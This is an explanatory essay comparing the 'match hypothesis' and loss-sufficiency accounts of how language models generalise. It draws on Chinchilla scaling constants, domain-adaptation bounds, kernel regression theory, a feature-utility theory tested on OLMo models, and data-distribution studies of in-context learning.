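# Does the Structure of Training Data or Raw Scale Decide How Models Generalise?

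## The two claims and what would tell them apart

In machine learning, a model generalises when it succeeds on cases that were not in its training data. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, do this often, for example when they answer questions that nobody has worded in quite the same way before. They also fail where their developers did not expect, and there are two competing explanations for where they succeed and where they fail.

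The match hypothesis holds that a model generalises to a task to the extent that its training data has the structure the task requires. More parameters, text and computing power help only within that limit. The rival loss-sufficiency claim holds that a model's average error in predicting text is enough to tell how it will generalise, regardless of how the model reached that error. This error falls steadily as developers build bigger models and train them for longer. Both positions have defenders, though neither name is standard.

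### Loss and its floor

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to give more probability to the tokens that actually came next. The training text is treated as a random sample from the training distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible document. Web pages, for example, may appear at a different rate from court judgments.

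Pretraining loss is the average penalty on text from the same source that developers held back from training. For a held-out text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared, given everything before it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A token that the model thought had an even chance costs 0.69 nats, and one it gave a chance of one in ten costs 2.30. A loss of 2 nats per token means that the true next token received a probability of about 0.14, taking the geometric average.

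No model reaches zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. If the source were a fair coin, the best possible forecaster would give each side a probability of one half and have a loss of 0.69 nats per toss. The lowest achievable loss on a distribution is called its entropy floor. A model's loss is the floor plus an excess, which is zero only when the model's probabilities match the source's for everything the source can produce. Two models exactly at the floor of the same distribution must therefore behave alike on text from that distribution, so for them the loss-sufficiency claim is a theorem, at least on such text. Real models are above the floor, where the claim is empirical.

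A test on "familiar ground" is technically called an in-distribution test, meaning that its cases come from the same source as the training data. An out-of-distribution test draws its cases from a different source. If a model trains on sums of numbers with up to five digits, new sums of five-digit numbers are in-distribution and sums of twelve-digit numbers are out-of-distribution. Pretraining loss is an in-distribution measurement by definition, and the theorem about models on the floor gives no guarantee for the twelve-digit sums.

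### The scaling law

Loss became a serious candidate for predicting ability because it is itself so predictable. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their final losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is the entropy floor (E in the original paper). The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however good the training. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from taking a finite number of training steps on a finite sample of text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast each shrinks as N or D grows.

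Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants from 240 data points read off a figure in the original paper, and got L₀ = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.53 nats for a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. It predicts about 1.97 for Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built based on their analysis, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying both quantities by 70, which takes roughly 4,900 times the compute, removes about three quarters of the excess over the floor. A model half Chinchilla's size would reach the same loss if it trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, so the two models would be an example of "equal loss, however reached".

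The constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. The original estimate of the floor was 1.69, and Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy largely to an optimiser that had stopped too early. Fixing the optimiser does not remove all the uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When extrapolated far beyond the data, these alternative fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Any estimate of how close a particular model is to the entropy floor is therefore uncertain too.

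The constants also depend on the dataset. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that, for the same compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply a best model size of 40 billion parameters on a corpus called MassiveWeb and 73 billion on another, C4. Some of that gap may come from method, since the two figures rest on different fitting procedures, which disagreed even on a single corpus. But the dependence is unsurprising, because L₀ is a property of the text. The formula has no term for how the data is organised, or for any task other than predicting more of the same text, so inferring a model's abilities from L takes a further argument.

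### From scale to loss, and from loss to ability

The scaling hypothesis is usually traced to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Looking back over chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, Sutton observed that researchers kept building human knowledge into their systems, that this helped for a while, and that general methods of search and learning then overtook those systems as computation became cheaper. He was criticising hand-built knowledge inside the algorithm. The essay barely mentions training data and never mentions loss, so it conflicts with the match hypothesis less than people sometimes suppose. Someone can accept all of it and still think that the contents of the data decide what a general method will learn.

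In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written just after OpenAI released GPT-3, Branwen (2020) proposed that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks and sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to fit all the data. He based this argument on prediction error, measured in bits per character. A model that guesses characters at random has an error of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies cuts that to about 5, spelling to 3 or 4, and word associations to just under 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. Later gains matter a great deal to readers but barely change the average. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for a named person beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen estimates that people achieve about 0.7 bits. He attributes the remaining gap between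 a model and people to everything the model still gets wrong, including causality, common sense and long arguments, so a model that closed the gap would have to have learned them.

Branwen acknowledged that although a model with low enough loss would have to be capable, his argument did not guarantee that training would reach that loss. Learning the subtle signals might take more text than exists, or the model might keep learning surface facts and never learn the deeper regularities. GPT-3 persuaded him that these worries had not come true, but it did not persuade everyone. A sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' argument, starting with the premise that loss would keep falling, and predicted that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not.

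His version of the hypothesis also gives data a larger role than its name suggests. He cites, for example, game-playing agents that got worse at unseen levels when trained on hundreds of levels, but began to generalise when trained on thousands. He argued that large networks learn shortcuts unless the data is varied enough to make shortcuts inefficient, a claim that a defender of the match hypothesis could also accept.

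The dispute becomes sharp only when somebody asserts that loss is enough. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, did so: models with the same pretraining loss perform the same on downstream tasks, whatever combination of parameters and tokens produced the loss, and their own training runs largely bore this out. They also explained why nobody should take it for granted. The probability that a model gives the right answer y to a prompt x is

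p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ(y | x)),

where ℓ(y | x) is the loss on that particular answer. Pretraining loss averages over every token in every document. The loss on one kind of question can differ from that average, and if nothing like the question appears in the corpus, ℓ(y | x) measures generalisation, which may depend on other things.

Du and colleagues limited their claim to models that share a fixed corpus, tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and architecture. On a narrow reading, which keeps this condition, loss summarises model size and training length for a given corpus. This is compatible with the match hypothesis because the structure of the data never varies. A broad reading drops the condition and treats loss as summarising the corpus as well. Du and colleagues do not defend the broad reading, and they warn that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable. But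 ranking models from different developers by loss alone requires the broad reading, which conflicts with the match hypothesis.

### A weak form, a strong form, and four meanings of "match"

The match hypothesis has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that, of two models with the same number of parameters and the same amount of training text, the one whose data better suits the task will do better at it. Hardly anyone denies this. A model trained only on English will be worse at Turkish than a model of the same size whose data includes Turkish. The strong form is that scale cannot make up for a missing match, so a model whose data lacks the relevant structure will keep failing however large it gets. Even if scale can make up for a poor match, the amount of extra compute required matters. If a model needs ten times as much, scaling up is a workable solution, but if it needs ten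 billion times as much, the strong form is true in practice, though false in the limit.

"Match" itself is slippery, and people who agree about the hypothesis may have different things in mind. Four of them need separating.

- Content frequency is how often the target's subject matter appears in the data. A model that has read ten thousand discussions of contract law has a better match to a contract-law exam than one that has read ten.
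- Combination coverage is the share of possible combinations of known elements that appears in training. A model may have seen red cubes, blue cubes and blue spheres, and face its first red sphere in the test.
- Task diversity is the number of distinct tasks in the data, as opposed to the number of examples, as with the agents that began to generalise after thousands of game levels and did not after hundreds.
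- Shared computation is a matter of whether predicting the data calls for the same procedure as the target task. Matching up nested brackets in computer code requires keeping track of what is still open, and so does finding the verb that belongs to the subject of a long sentence, although the two have no vocabulary in common.

These can differ, even for something as simple as addition. A corpus may contain many worked sums, so that content frequency is high, but so few different ones that a network can store the answers. Branwen guessed that a network could memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general algorithm for adding would take up. Fitting the data doesn't require the computation needed for an unfamiliar sum until there are too many different sums to store in that space. Counting pages about arithmetic would indicate an excellent match in both cases.

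Frequency is the easiest of the four to measure, since it takes only a search of the corpus. Combinations and tasks can also be counted once a researcher has decided what the elements are and where one task ends and the next begins, which is far from obvious for ordinary web text. Shared computation is the hardest to establish and probably the most interesting. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) base their case on it in *You Are What You Eat*. They argue that patterns in the data shape the algorithms that form inside a network, and that those algorithms determine how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. They present this as a position and a research programme, and concede that these causal links are poorly understood.

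### How each claim can become empty

Because "match" is vague, the hypothesis can become circular. Suppose a model fails at a spatial puzzle and someone explains that its training data lacked spatial structure. A later model solves the puzzle, and the same person concludes that its data must have had that structure. If success on the task is the only evidence of match, no result can count against the hypothesis. To avoid this, researchers need to measure match from the data and the task before anyone sees the score, and there are several candidate measures.

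Loss-sufficiency also has an empty version, in which "loss" means the loss on the test answers instead of the average loss over general text. This version is true by definition, at least when the score is the probability of the right answer, because p(y | x) = exp(−ℓ(y | x)). The claim has content only if the loss is measured on something other than the task.

Philosophers have pressed a similar charge against the scaling hypothesis. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, split it in two. What they call the weak version is the power law: test loss falls in a regular way as compute rises. Evidence could refute that tomorrow, if the curve went flat. They find it uninteresting by itself, since nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with ability. Their strong version adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls, and this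 they judge unfalsifiable. (Branwen uses "weak" and "strong" differently. His weak scaling hypothesis is the view that researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece, and then scale them.)

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument depends on the word "unexpectedly". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A hypothesis built on this definition does not specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. If a large model lacks one, a believer can always claim that it will appear in a larger model that nobody has built yet. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also argue that a sudden jump may come from the scoring rule, since marking a long sum as right or wrong can make steady improvement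 look like a leap, and that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. They recommend that researchers use a range of metrics, including continuous ones, and register in advance which abilities they expect.

The argument works against the open-ended version, I would say were this a matter of taste; it has much less force against loss-sufficiency.

One pair of models with equal loss and clearly unequal ability would refute the broad reading. The match hypothesis can also be refuted if its defenders commit to a measure of match before the test.

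### Two models with the same loss

Suppose two models are trained on differently structured corpora. Their losses on their own corpora can't be compared directly, because the lowest achievable loss varies with the text. A loss of 2.0 is close to perfect if the lowest achievable loss is 1.8, but mediocre if it is 1.2. Du and colleagues suggest scoring such models on a common public text and correcting for differences in vocabulary. Suppose the two models have equal losses on that text, and one corpus matches some target task much better than the other, by a measure fixed in advance.

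Loss-sufficiency, on the broad reading, predicts that both models will get the same score on the task. The strong form of the match hypothesis predicts that the well-matched model will succeed and the other will fail. The weak form by itself fits either result, because it concerns models of equal scale, not equal loss. Better-structured data might help a model by lowering its loss, in which case holding loss fixed would remove the advantage. To predict a gap, defenders of the weak form also have to claim that structure affects ability in some way that average loss doesn't measure.

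Arithmetically, two models can easily have the same average loss on the common text even if one is much better on the part that resembles the target task. If that part is 1% of the text, and the first model's loss on it is 1.5 nats while the second's is 2.5, the gap adds 0.01 nats to the second model's average. The second model can offset this by being about 0.01 nats better on everything else.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe another, which does not need the losses to differ anywhere in the training data. Two networks can fit it equally well by different internal methods and part company only on unfamiliar inputs. They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of models in which many parameter settings do the same job. For two candidate solutions u and v, and n training examples, the theory gives the log-odds in favour of u as approximately

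n · [ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] + log n · [λ(v) − λ(u)],

where ℓ is the loss of each solution and λ a measure of its complexity. When the losses are equal the first term disappears, and the simpler solution wins. Since λ depends on the distribution that generated the data, a differently structured corpus can change which solution counts as simpler. The result holds for Bayesian inference, and developers train networks by gradient descent, so it shows how the match hypothesis could be true at equal loss without showing that it is.

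Making both models larger while keeping their losses equal to each other would distinguish the remaining positions. If their scores are equal at every size, loss-sufficiency remains viable. If the scores differ at small sizes but converge as the models grow, structure had an effect that loss did not capture, but scale could overcome it. The strong form holds only if the gap persists, with the poorly matched model still failing at sizes where its loss is well below the level at which the other model first succeeded.

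## Theory of what a model of a given size learns from a mixture of tasks

Learning theorists were studying mismatched training and test data long before large language models existed. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) studied how badly a model could perform under such a mismatch, using the example of a spam filter trained on one group of people's email and then used by someone whose email looks different.

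### A guarantee, and why it is too loose

Their answer is an inequality that holds for any classifier that sorts cases into two classes:

E(T) ≤ E(S) + ½ · d(S, T) + J

E(S) is the classifier's error rate on the source distribution S, which supplied its training data, and E(T) is its error rate on the target distribution T. d(S, T) is the distance between the two distributions. J (λ in the original) is the lowest combined error on S and T that any single classifier of the same kind can achieve. If the old users and the new one disagree about what counts as spam, J is large, because no single filter can satisfy them all.

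Ben-David and colleagues defined the distance d(S, T) using pairs of classifiers. For each pair, they compared how often the two disagree on the source with how often they disagree on the target, and d(S, T) is twice the largest gap over all pairs. They rejected the more obvious distance, twice the largest gap between the probabilities that S and T give to any set of emails, because nobody can estimate it reliably from samples and it counts differences that don't affect any classifier of the relevant kind.

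Given this definition, the inequality follows from adding three bounds. A classifier's target error is at most the target error of the best joint classifier plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate is at most ½ · d(S, T) higher than the rate at which they disagree on the source. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

The bound limits target error by a distance between the training data and the task, so it looks like a version of the match hypothesis, but it can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a network learns to mark proposed sums of up to five digits as right or wrong, and is then tested on twelve-digit sums. If networks of this kind are flexible enough, some pair of them will agree on every short sum and disagree on every long one. Then d(S, T) is 2, its maximum, and the bound on the error rate is at least 1. Every classifier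 satisfies that, including one that has learned to add perfectly and one that gets every long sum wrong.

Larger models make matters worse. A richer class of classifiers may contain a better joint classifier, which lowers J, but it also contains more pairs that could disagree, so d(S, T) can only rise or stay the same. The full theorem also has a term for estimating the distance from m unlabelled examples of each distribution:

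4 · √((2V · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million, this term alone stays above 1 until there are about 670 million examples from each distribution. For common types of network, the VC dimension grows faster than the number of parameters. The guarantee therefore weakens as networks grow, although in practice larger networks tend to do better.

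Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds of this family and found that none of the original papers had computed the value of its whole bound. They tested four promising ones on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Conditions were favourable because every sort of target image also appeared in the source data, and none was more than about 11 times as common in the target. All four bounds still exceeded 1, which made them uninformative. Some became informative after a refinement that measures how far training moves a network from an early version of itself trained briefly on part of the data. A language model facing a task absent from its corpus lacks this overlap between source and target data.

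Even a tight bound would only describe worst-case performance. A theory has to describe typical performance to predict which tasks a model will learn.

### Which targets need few examples

Such a theory exists for kernel regression, which predicts the value at a new point from the values at the training points, giving more weight to similar points. The kernel is the function that measures similarity. Kernel regression is relevant to neural networks because an infinitely wide network, trained from a suitable random start, behaves like kernel regression with a particular kernel. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) uses methods from statistical physics to derive a formula for kernel regression's average error on new cases.

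The kernel and the distribution of inputs together determine a set of basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a positive number called its eigenvalue, η. Any target that the kernel can express is a weighted sum of these patterns. After P training examples, the function that kernel regression has learned contains, on average, a fraction

Pη / (Pη + κ)

of each pattern in the target. The number κ is the same for all patterns and comes from solving an equation that involves all the eigenvalues. When a pattern with a large eigenvalue is 90% learned, one with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller is only about 8% learned. This preference for large-eigenvalue patterns is called spectral bias.

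A target is therefore easy to learn if most of it lies along the patterns with large eigenvalues. Canatar and colleagues called this property task-model alignment. They measured it by ranking the patterns by eigenvalue and computing the share of the target's variance in the first one, the first two, and so on. Of two noise-free targets on the same inputs, the one whose share rises faster has a lower relative error at every number of examples. They illustrated this with handwritten digits and a kernel taken from a two-layer network. The eigenvalues for images of 0s and 1s were nearly the same as for images of 8s and 9s, but more of the distinction between 0 and 1 lay in the leading patterns, and kernel regression learned it from fewer examples.

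Researchers can compute this measure of match before seeing any test score, so it avoids the possible circularity of looser versions of the match hypothesis. It requires labels for a sample of cases, and its result depends on the model as well as the data, since a different architecture means a different kernel. A similar learning order also appears outside kernel regression. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work on small language models that use the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. These models learned pairs of adjacent tokens first, then longer sequences, and only later how to match nested brackets.

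*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) extends the formula to test inputs that come from a different distribution than the training inputs. The patterns are uncorrelated and of equal average size on the training inputs, but not necessarily on the test inputs, where an "overlap matrix" records how they relate to one another. If the test inputs fall mainly where the poorly learned patterns are close to zero, the error is lower than it would be on the training distribution. Canatar et al. took 1,000 images of 8s and 9s and used the formula to find test distributions that would make the error as low or as high as possible. The errors of real networks on those distributions followed the predictions closely. A distance like d(S, T) can't represent a mismatch that lowers the error.

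A similar result holds for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer whose prompts consisted of points generated by a hidden linear rule. They varied the number of distinct rules in pretraining and the directions in which those rules tended to lie. Adding more distinct rules lowered the error when the test rules lay along directions that were prominent in pretraining, but could raise it when they lay along weak ones. Pretraining on the same distribution of rules as the test was not always best. A measure of the alignment between pretraining and test rules explained these results in the simplified model, and also predicted the errors of full nonlinear transformers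 on the same kind of regression. The number of distinct pretraining tasks is therefore not enough to judge how well the training data match the target, unless one also knows where those tasks lie relative to it.

### What a small model cannot learn from any amount of data

Kernel theory treats networks as infinitely wide, so it can't settle what extra parameters contribute. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question for a fixed mixture of training tasks. It starts from the scaling law for pretraining loss, in which unlimited text would remove the data penalty but leave the parameter penalty, A/N^α. A small model's loss therefore can't fall below a certain level however much text it trains on, while a sufficiently large model can get below that level with a finite amount of text.

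With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, even with unlimited training text. Huang and colleagues call the part of a larger model's improvement that a small model could recover by training on more text "learnable via data scaling", and the part it could never recover "learnable via model scaling".

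In their own version of the argument, they infer the advantage of size from the loss exponent being larger with unlimited data (α ≈ 0.46) than when developers divide their compute optimally between parameters and data (0.34). These figures don't fit the formula. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the optimal division keeps the two penalties in a fixed ratio, so both losses must fall with the same exponent, α. The conclusion still holds, because it depends only on the penalty A/N^α that remains with unlimited data. It assumes that the power law continues to hold at unlimited data, which they acknowledge it may not. The argument also doesn't show which parts of the data the small model misses.

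### Features enter in order of utility

Huang and colleagues built a mixture of regression tasks simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a list of random numbers, and the right answer for a task depends only on the list's components along certain directions, called features. A feature's strength λ is how much the average squared error on its task rises if the model ignores it. A task's frequency π is its share of the training examples. A task is more complex if its features' strengths fall off slowly from strongest to weakest, because many features matter.

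The model compresses every input into N numbers with a layer that all tasks share, and then applies a separate linear readout for each task. N is the model's width. Once the readouts are as good as they can be, the loss on a task is the sum of the strengths of the features that the shared layer has thrown away. The total loss weights each task by its frequency, so throwing away one feature costs

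u = π · λ,

which the authors call the feature's utility. With room for N features, the lowest total loss comes from keeping the N with the largest utilities. That is their main theorem. Formally, the best shared layer spans the top N eigenvectors of M = Σ πₖCₖ, where Cₖ is a matrix that holds the features and strengths of task k.

For example, suppose a model learns two tasks that have no features in common, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The table shows which feature each extra unit of width adds, and that feature's utility, when the rarer task makes up 8% of the data and when it makes up 30%.

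| Width | Rare task at 8% | Rare task at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | common, 1st feature (0.920) | common, 1st feature (0.700) |
| 2 | common, 2nd feature (0.230) | **rare, 1st feature (0.300)** |
| 3 | common, 3rd feature (0.102) | common, 2nd feature (0.175) |
| 4 | **rare, 1st feature (0.080)** | common, 3rd feature (0.078) |
| 5 | common, 4th feature (0.058) | **rare, 2nd feature (0.075)** |

When the rare task makes up 8% of the training data, a model of width 3 learns nothing about it, and a model of width 4 learns its most important feature. At 30%, a width of 2 is enough to learn that feature. Either widening the model or raising the task's share of the data can get the model to learn the task.

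The model of width 3 could represent the rare feature if it gave up the third common feature. That exchange would raise its total loss by about 0.022, so training on this mixture works against it, although a different mixture would favour it. Huang and colleagues make the same point about real models, noting that developers can often use later training to teach a small model something it failed to learn in pretraining.

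How much more width a model needs to learn a rarer task depends on how quickly the feature strengths in the common task fall off. In this example, when the rare task's share of the data, π, is small, the width needed for its first feature is about 1/√π, which is 10 if the share is 1% and 100 if it is 0.01%. If the strengths in the common task fell off more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the width needed would be about 1/π, and the same hundredfold cut in frequency would require a hundredfold increase in width instead of a tenfold one. If the rare task never appears in the data, its features have zero utility and no width is enough.

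That last statement assumes that the tasks share no features. A shared feature's utility is the sum of its contributions to each task. Suppose the rare task's strongest feature were also the common task's fourth strongest. If the rare task made up 8% of the data, the feature's utility would be 0.92/16 + 0.08, or about 0.14, and a model would learn it at width 3 instead of 4. If the rare task were absent from the data, a wide enough model would still learn the feature from the common task. This is the linear version of shared computation in the match hypothesis, and a search of the corpus for examples of the rare task would miss it.

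Huang and colleagues tested the theorem by training networks on mixtures of 32 tasks. In the cleanest test, each task had one feature of equal strength, so the theory predicts that a model needs a width of exactly k to learn the k-th most common task. The observed widths matched this prediction to within the spacing of the widths they tried. In another test, they made the rarest tasks the most complex, and utility still predicted the order of learning, though frequency alone did not. They also extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, and the tasks that a network had failed to learn by 100,000 steps did not improve. This supports the idea that the network was too narrow to learn those tasks and that more data of the same kind would not help.

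### Why small models forget rare tasks

The theorem describes the best solution, but not how training reaches it when examples of a task are rare. Each gradient step moves the parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss on the current batch of examples. If common tasks fill almost every batch, their updates might erase what the model learned from the last rare example.

Huang and colleagues show that the size of this disturbance depends on how much of the common tasks remains unlearned. Write δ for that remainder, measured in the same units as utility. The common tasks' gradient then has a size of at most

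2 · √(μ₁ · δ),

where μ₁ is the largest utility among the common features. A wide model can learn nearly everything about the common tasks, so δ becomes small and the common updates almost stop. A narrow model always has common features left to learn, and they keep pulling on its parameters.

A model keeps a rare feature permanently only if that feature's utility exceeds that of the weakest common feature the model would otherwise hold. In the two-task example at 8%, the weakest common feature in a width-3 model has a utility of 0.102, so a rare feature with a utility of 0.080 may appear briefly after a rare batch but will not last. At width 4, the weakest common feature would have a utility of only 0.058, so the model keeps the rare feature instead.

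The paper also derives the rate of forgetting for a single neuron shared by two tasks. If an update on the rare task turns the neuron by a small angle towards that task's feature, the angle shrinks to about e^(−2ηG) times its original size after G updates on the common task, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a gap of 1,000 updates, about 14% of the angle is left when the next rare example arrives.

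This implies that timing should matter as well as average frequency. In a test of this, the rare task was withheld for up to 1,280 steps and all the missing examples were then supplied in one batch, which kept the overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each of these batches but lost it before the next, while wide networks kept most of what they had learned and built on it. A small model can therefore learn different things from two datasets with identical task frequencies if the examples are spaced differently.

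### A test in real language models

The same group then looked for these effects in OLMo, an openly published family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained five sizes, with roughly 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public corpus. The sizes differed mainly in width.

Measuring how often a natural task occurs in web text is difficult because the same task can take many forms. The researchers avoided this problem by inventing tasks that the corpus was very unlikely to contain. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a label token that shows whether the first value is smaller than the second. For example, in "address analyze pony", "pony" stands for "true". In the modular-addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals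 the sum of the first two values, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The researchers used half for training and the other half to test whether a model had learned the rule or only memorised the pairs it saw.

Different runs mixed in these examples at rates from about one every ten batches to about a thousand per batch. At one per batch, a full run of 50,000 batches contains about 50,000 of them, or about 150,000 of the run's 210 billion tokens.

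Larger models learned the comparison task at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and their accuracy on unseen pairs rose along with their performance on the training pairs. Modular addition was harder, and only the larger models showed "grokking" on it, and only at the higher frequencies. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and later, often abruptly, begins to get new ones right. Models also learned more frequent tasks earlier. For comparison, the researchers tracked ordinary small sums and sentences in which a number "has increased" from one value to another, which both occur naturally in the corpus.

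The spacing of examples mattered here too. The researchers kept the overall frequency of the comparison task constant but varied how its examples were spaced, from one per batch to ten every ten batches and so on up to a hundred every hundred batches. Small gaps made almost no difference, but large gaps left the model with a higher loss on the task.

They also looked for the rule inside the networks. For the comparison task, they found a single direction in the first layer's output that encodes the order of all 100 tokens. When they replaced a token's position along that direction with another token's, the model's answer changed as expected in 96% of cases, which shows that the model was using the direction. For modular addition, they counted periodic patterns that networks are known to use for this task. In both tasks, these features correlated with accuracy on unseen pairs and appeared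 sooner in larger models and at higher frequencies. This is better evidence than test scores alone that width and frequency lead to the same kind of solution, at least for two tasks whose solutions researchers already know how to recognise.

The gradient measurements are less conclusive. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the researchers measured the cosine between each batch's update and the direction that would most improve the task, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means none. In the 1B model, batches that contained task examples had an average cosine of 0.08, while the contribution from ordinary text averaged almost exactly zero, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20M model, ordinary text alone produced an average of 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, so unrelated text was changing the relevant neurons, sometimes strongly, as the interference account predicts. But random directions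 overlap less in a larger space regardless of what a network has learned, so some of the difference would appear even if interference from common tasks had not declined as the theory describes.

The researchers also plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on C4, a corpus of general web text. The results bear directly on loss-sufficiency. When there were roughly ten or more task examples per batch, models of every size followed nearly the same curve, so a model's C4 loss predicted its task loss well. At one example per batch, the curves separated as the smaller models levelled off one after another, and larger models did better on the task than smaller ones with the same C4 loss.

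These models share a corpus, tokeniser and architecture, so for a rare task the loss-sufficiency claim fails even on its narrow reading. The evidence covers only loss on one artificial task, and the claim held up well when the task was more frequent. By itself, the evidence also doesn't support the match hypothesis, because the models had read the same data and those with more parameters did better.

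### How much of this is scale, and how much is data

In the theory, the data determine the order in which a model learns features, and the model's width determines how many it learns. A developer who trains models of several sizes on a fixed corpus will therefore see new abilities appear as size increases, and may credit scale. Changing the mixture at a fixed size can produce the same abilities, which may lead another developer to credit the data.

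In this theory, the strong form of the match hypothesis, that scale can't make up for missing structure, is false whenever a task appears in the data at all, since a wide enough model will eventually learn it. The hypothesis holds for a task whose features appear nowhere in the data, either in examples of that task or in any other. Between these extremes, how much scale is needed to make up for missing structure depends on how quickly the utilities of everything else in the corpus fall off, and nobody has measured those utilities for real text. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. The two-task example shows how that could happen, but they did not compare the efficiency of the two approaches for any natural task.

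They present their explanation as one of several, alongside the facts that larger networks can represent more functions and learn more from each example. They did not test the largest models or models trained on far more data than usual. In the OLMo runs they varied only frequency, because they had no good way to define the complexity of a natural task, so the role of complexity in the formula u = π · λ remains untested in language models.

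The linear theory omits several things that matter for the wider dispute. Its features exist from the start, and the model only selects among them. A deep network has to construct its features, and it may need simpler ones before it can build complicated ones. If so, the order of learning would depend on more than utility. Kernel theory has the same gap, because the kernel of an infinitely wide network and its patterns stay fixed during training. The regression model also receives fresh examples at every step and a label that identifies the task, so unlike a language model, it can't memorise a finite dataset or confuse one task with another.

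The theorem also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs. In the regression mixture, the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The unseen pairs in the OLMo experiment are new combinations of the same 100 tokens in the same format, and the training half contains about 50 pairs beginning with each token. A model that passes this test has learned a rule for those tokens from half of all possible pairs.

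## Experiments that change the statistics of training data and watch in-context learning

A stricter test of generalisation uses a rule that was absent from the model's training data. In-context learning, which leaves a model's weights (its parameters) unchanged, makes such a test possible. If a prompt lists three invented nouns with invented plurals and then gives a fourth noun, a model that produces the right plural must have picked up the rule from the prompt, since the rule exists nowhere else. GPT-3 could do this kind of task in 2020, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text, and much of the later research linked the ability to model size.

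In-context learning is useful for studying the roles of data structure and scale because small transformers with the same architecture and training budget may or may not acquire it, depending on their data. Researchers can build the training data from scratch, change one statistic and attribute any difference in the models' behaviour to that change.

### Clusters, rare items and unstable labels

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 830,000 parameters on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence had eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise which label went with which character,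 which the researchers called in-weights learning. If the ninth character also appeared among the first eight, the model could instead find the match and copy its label.

Two tests distinguished these strategies. The in-context test used four images each of two characters that the model had never seen, and randomly labelled one character 0 and the other 1, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The in-weights test used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth character did not appear among the first eight. Guessing on this test would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

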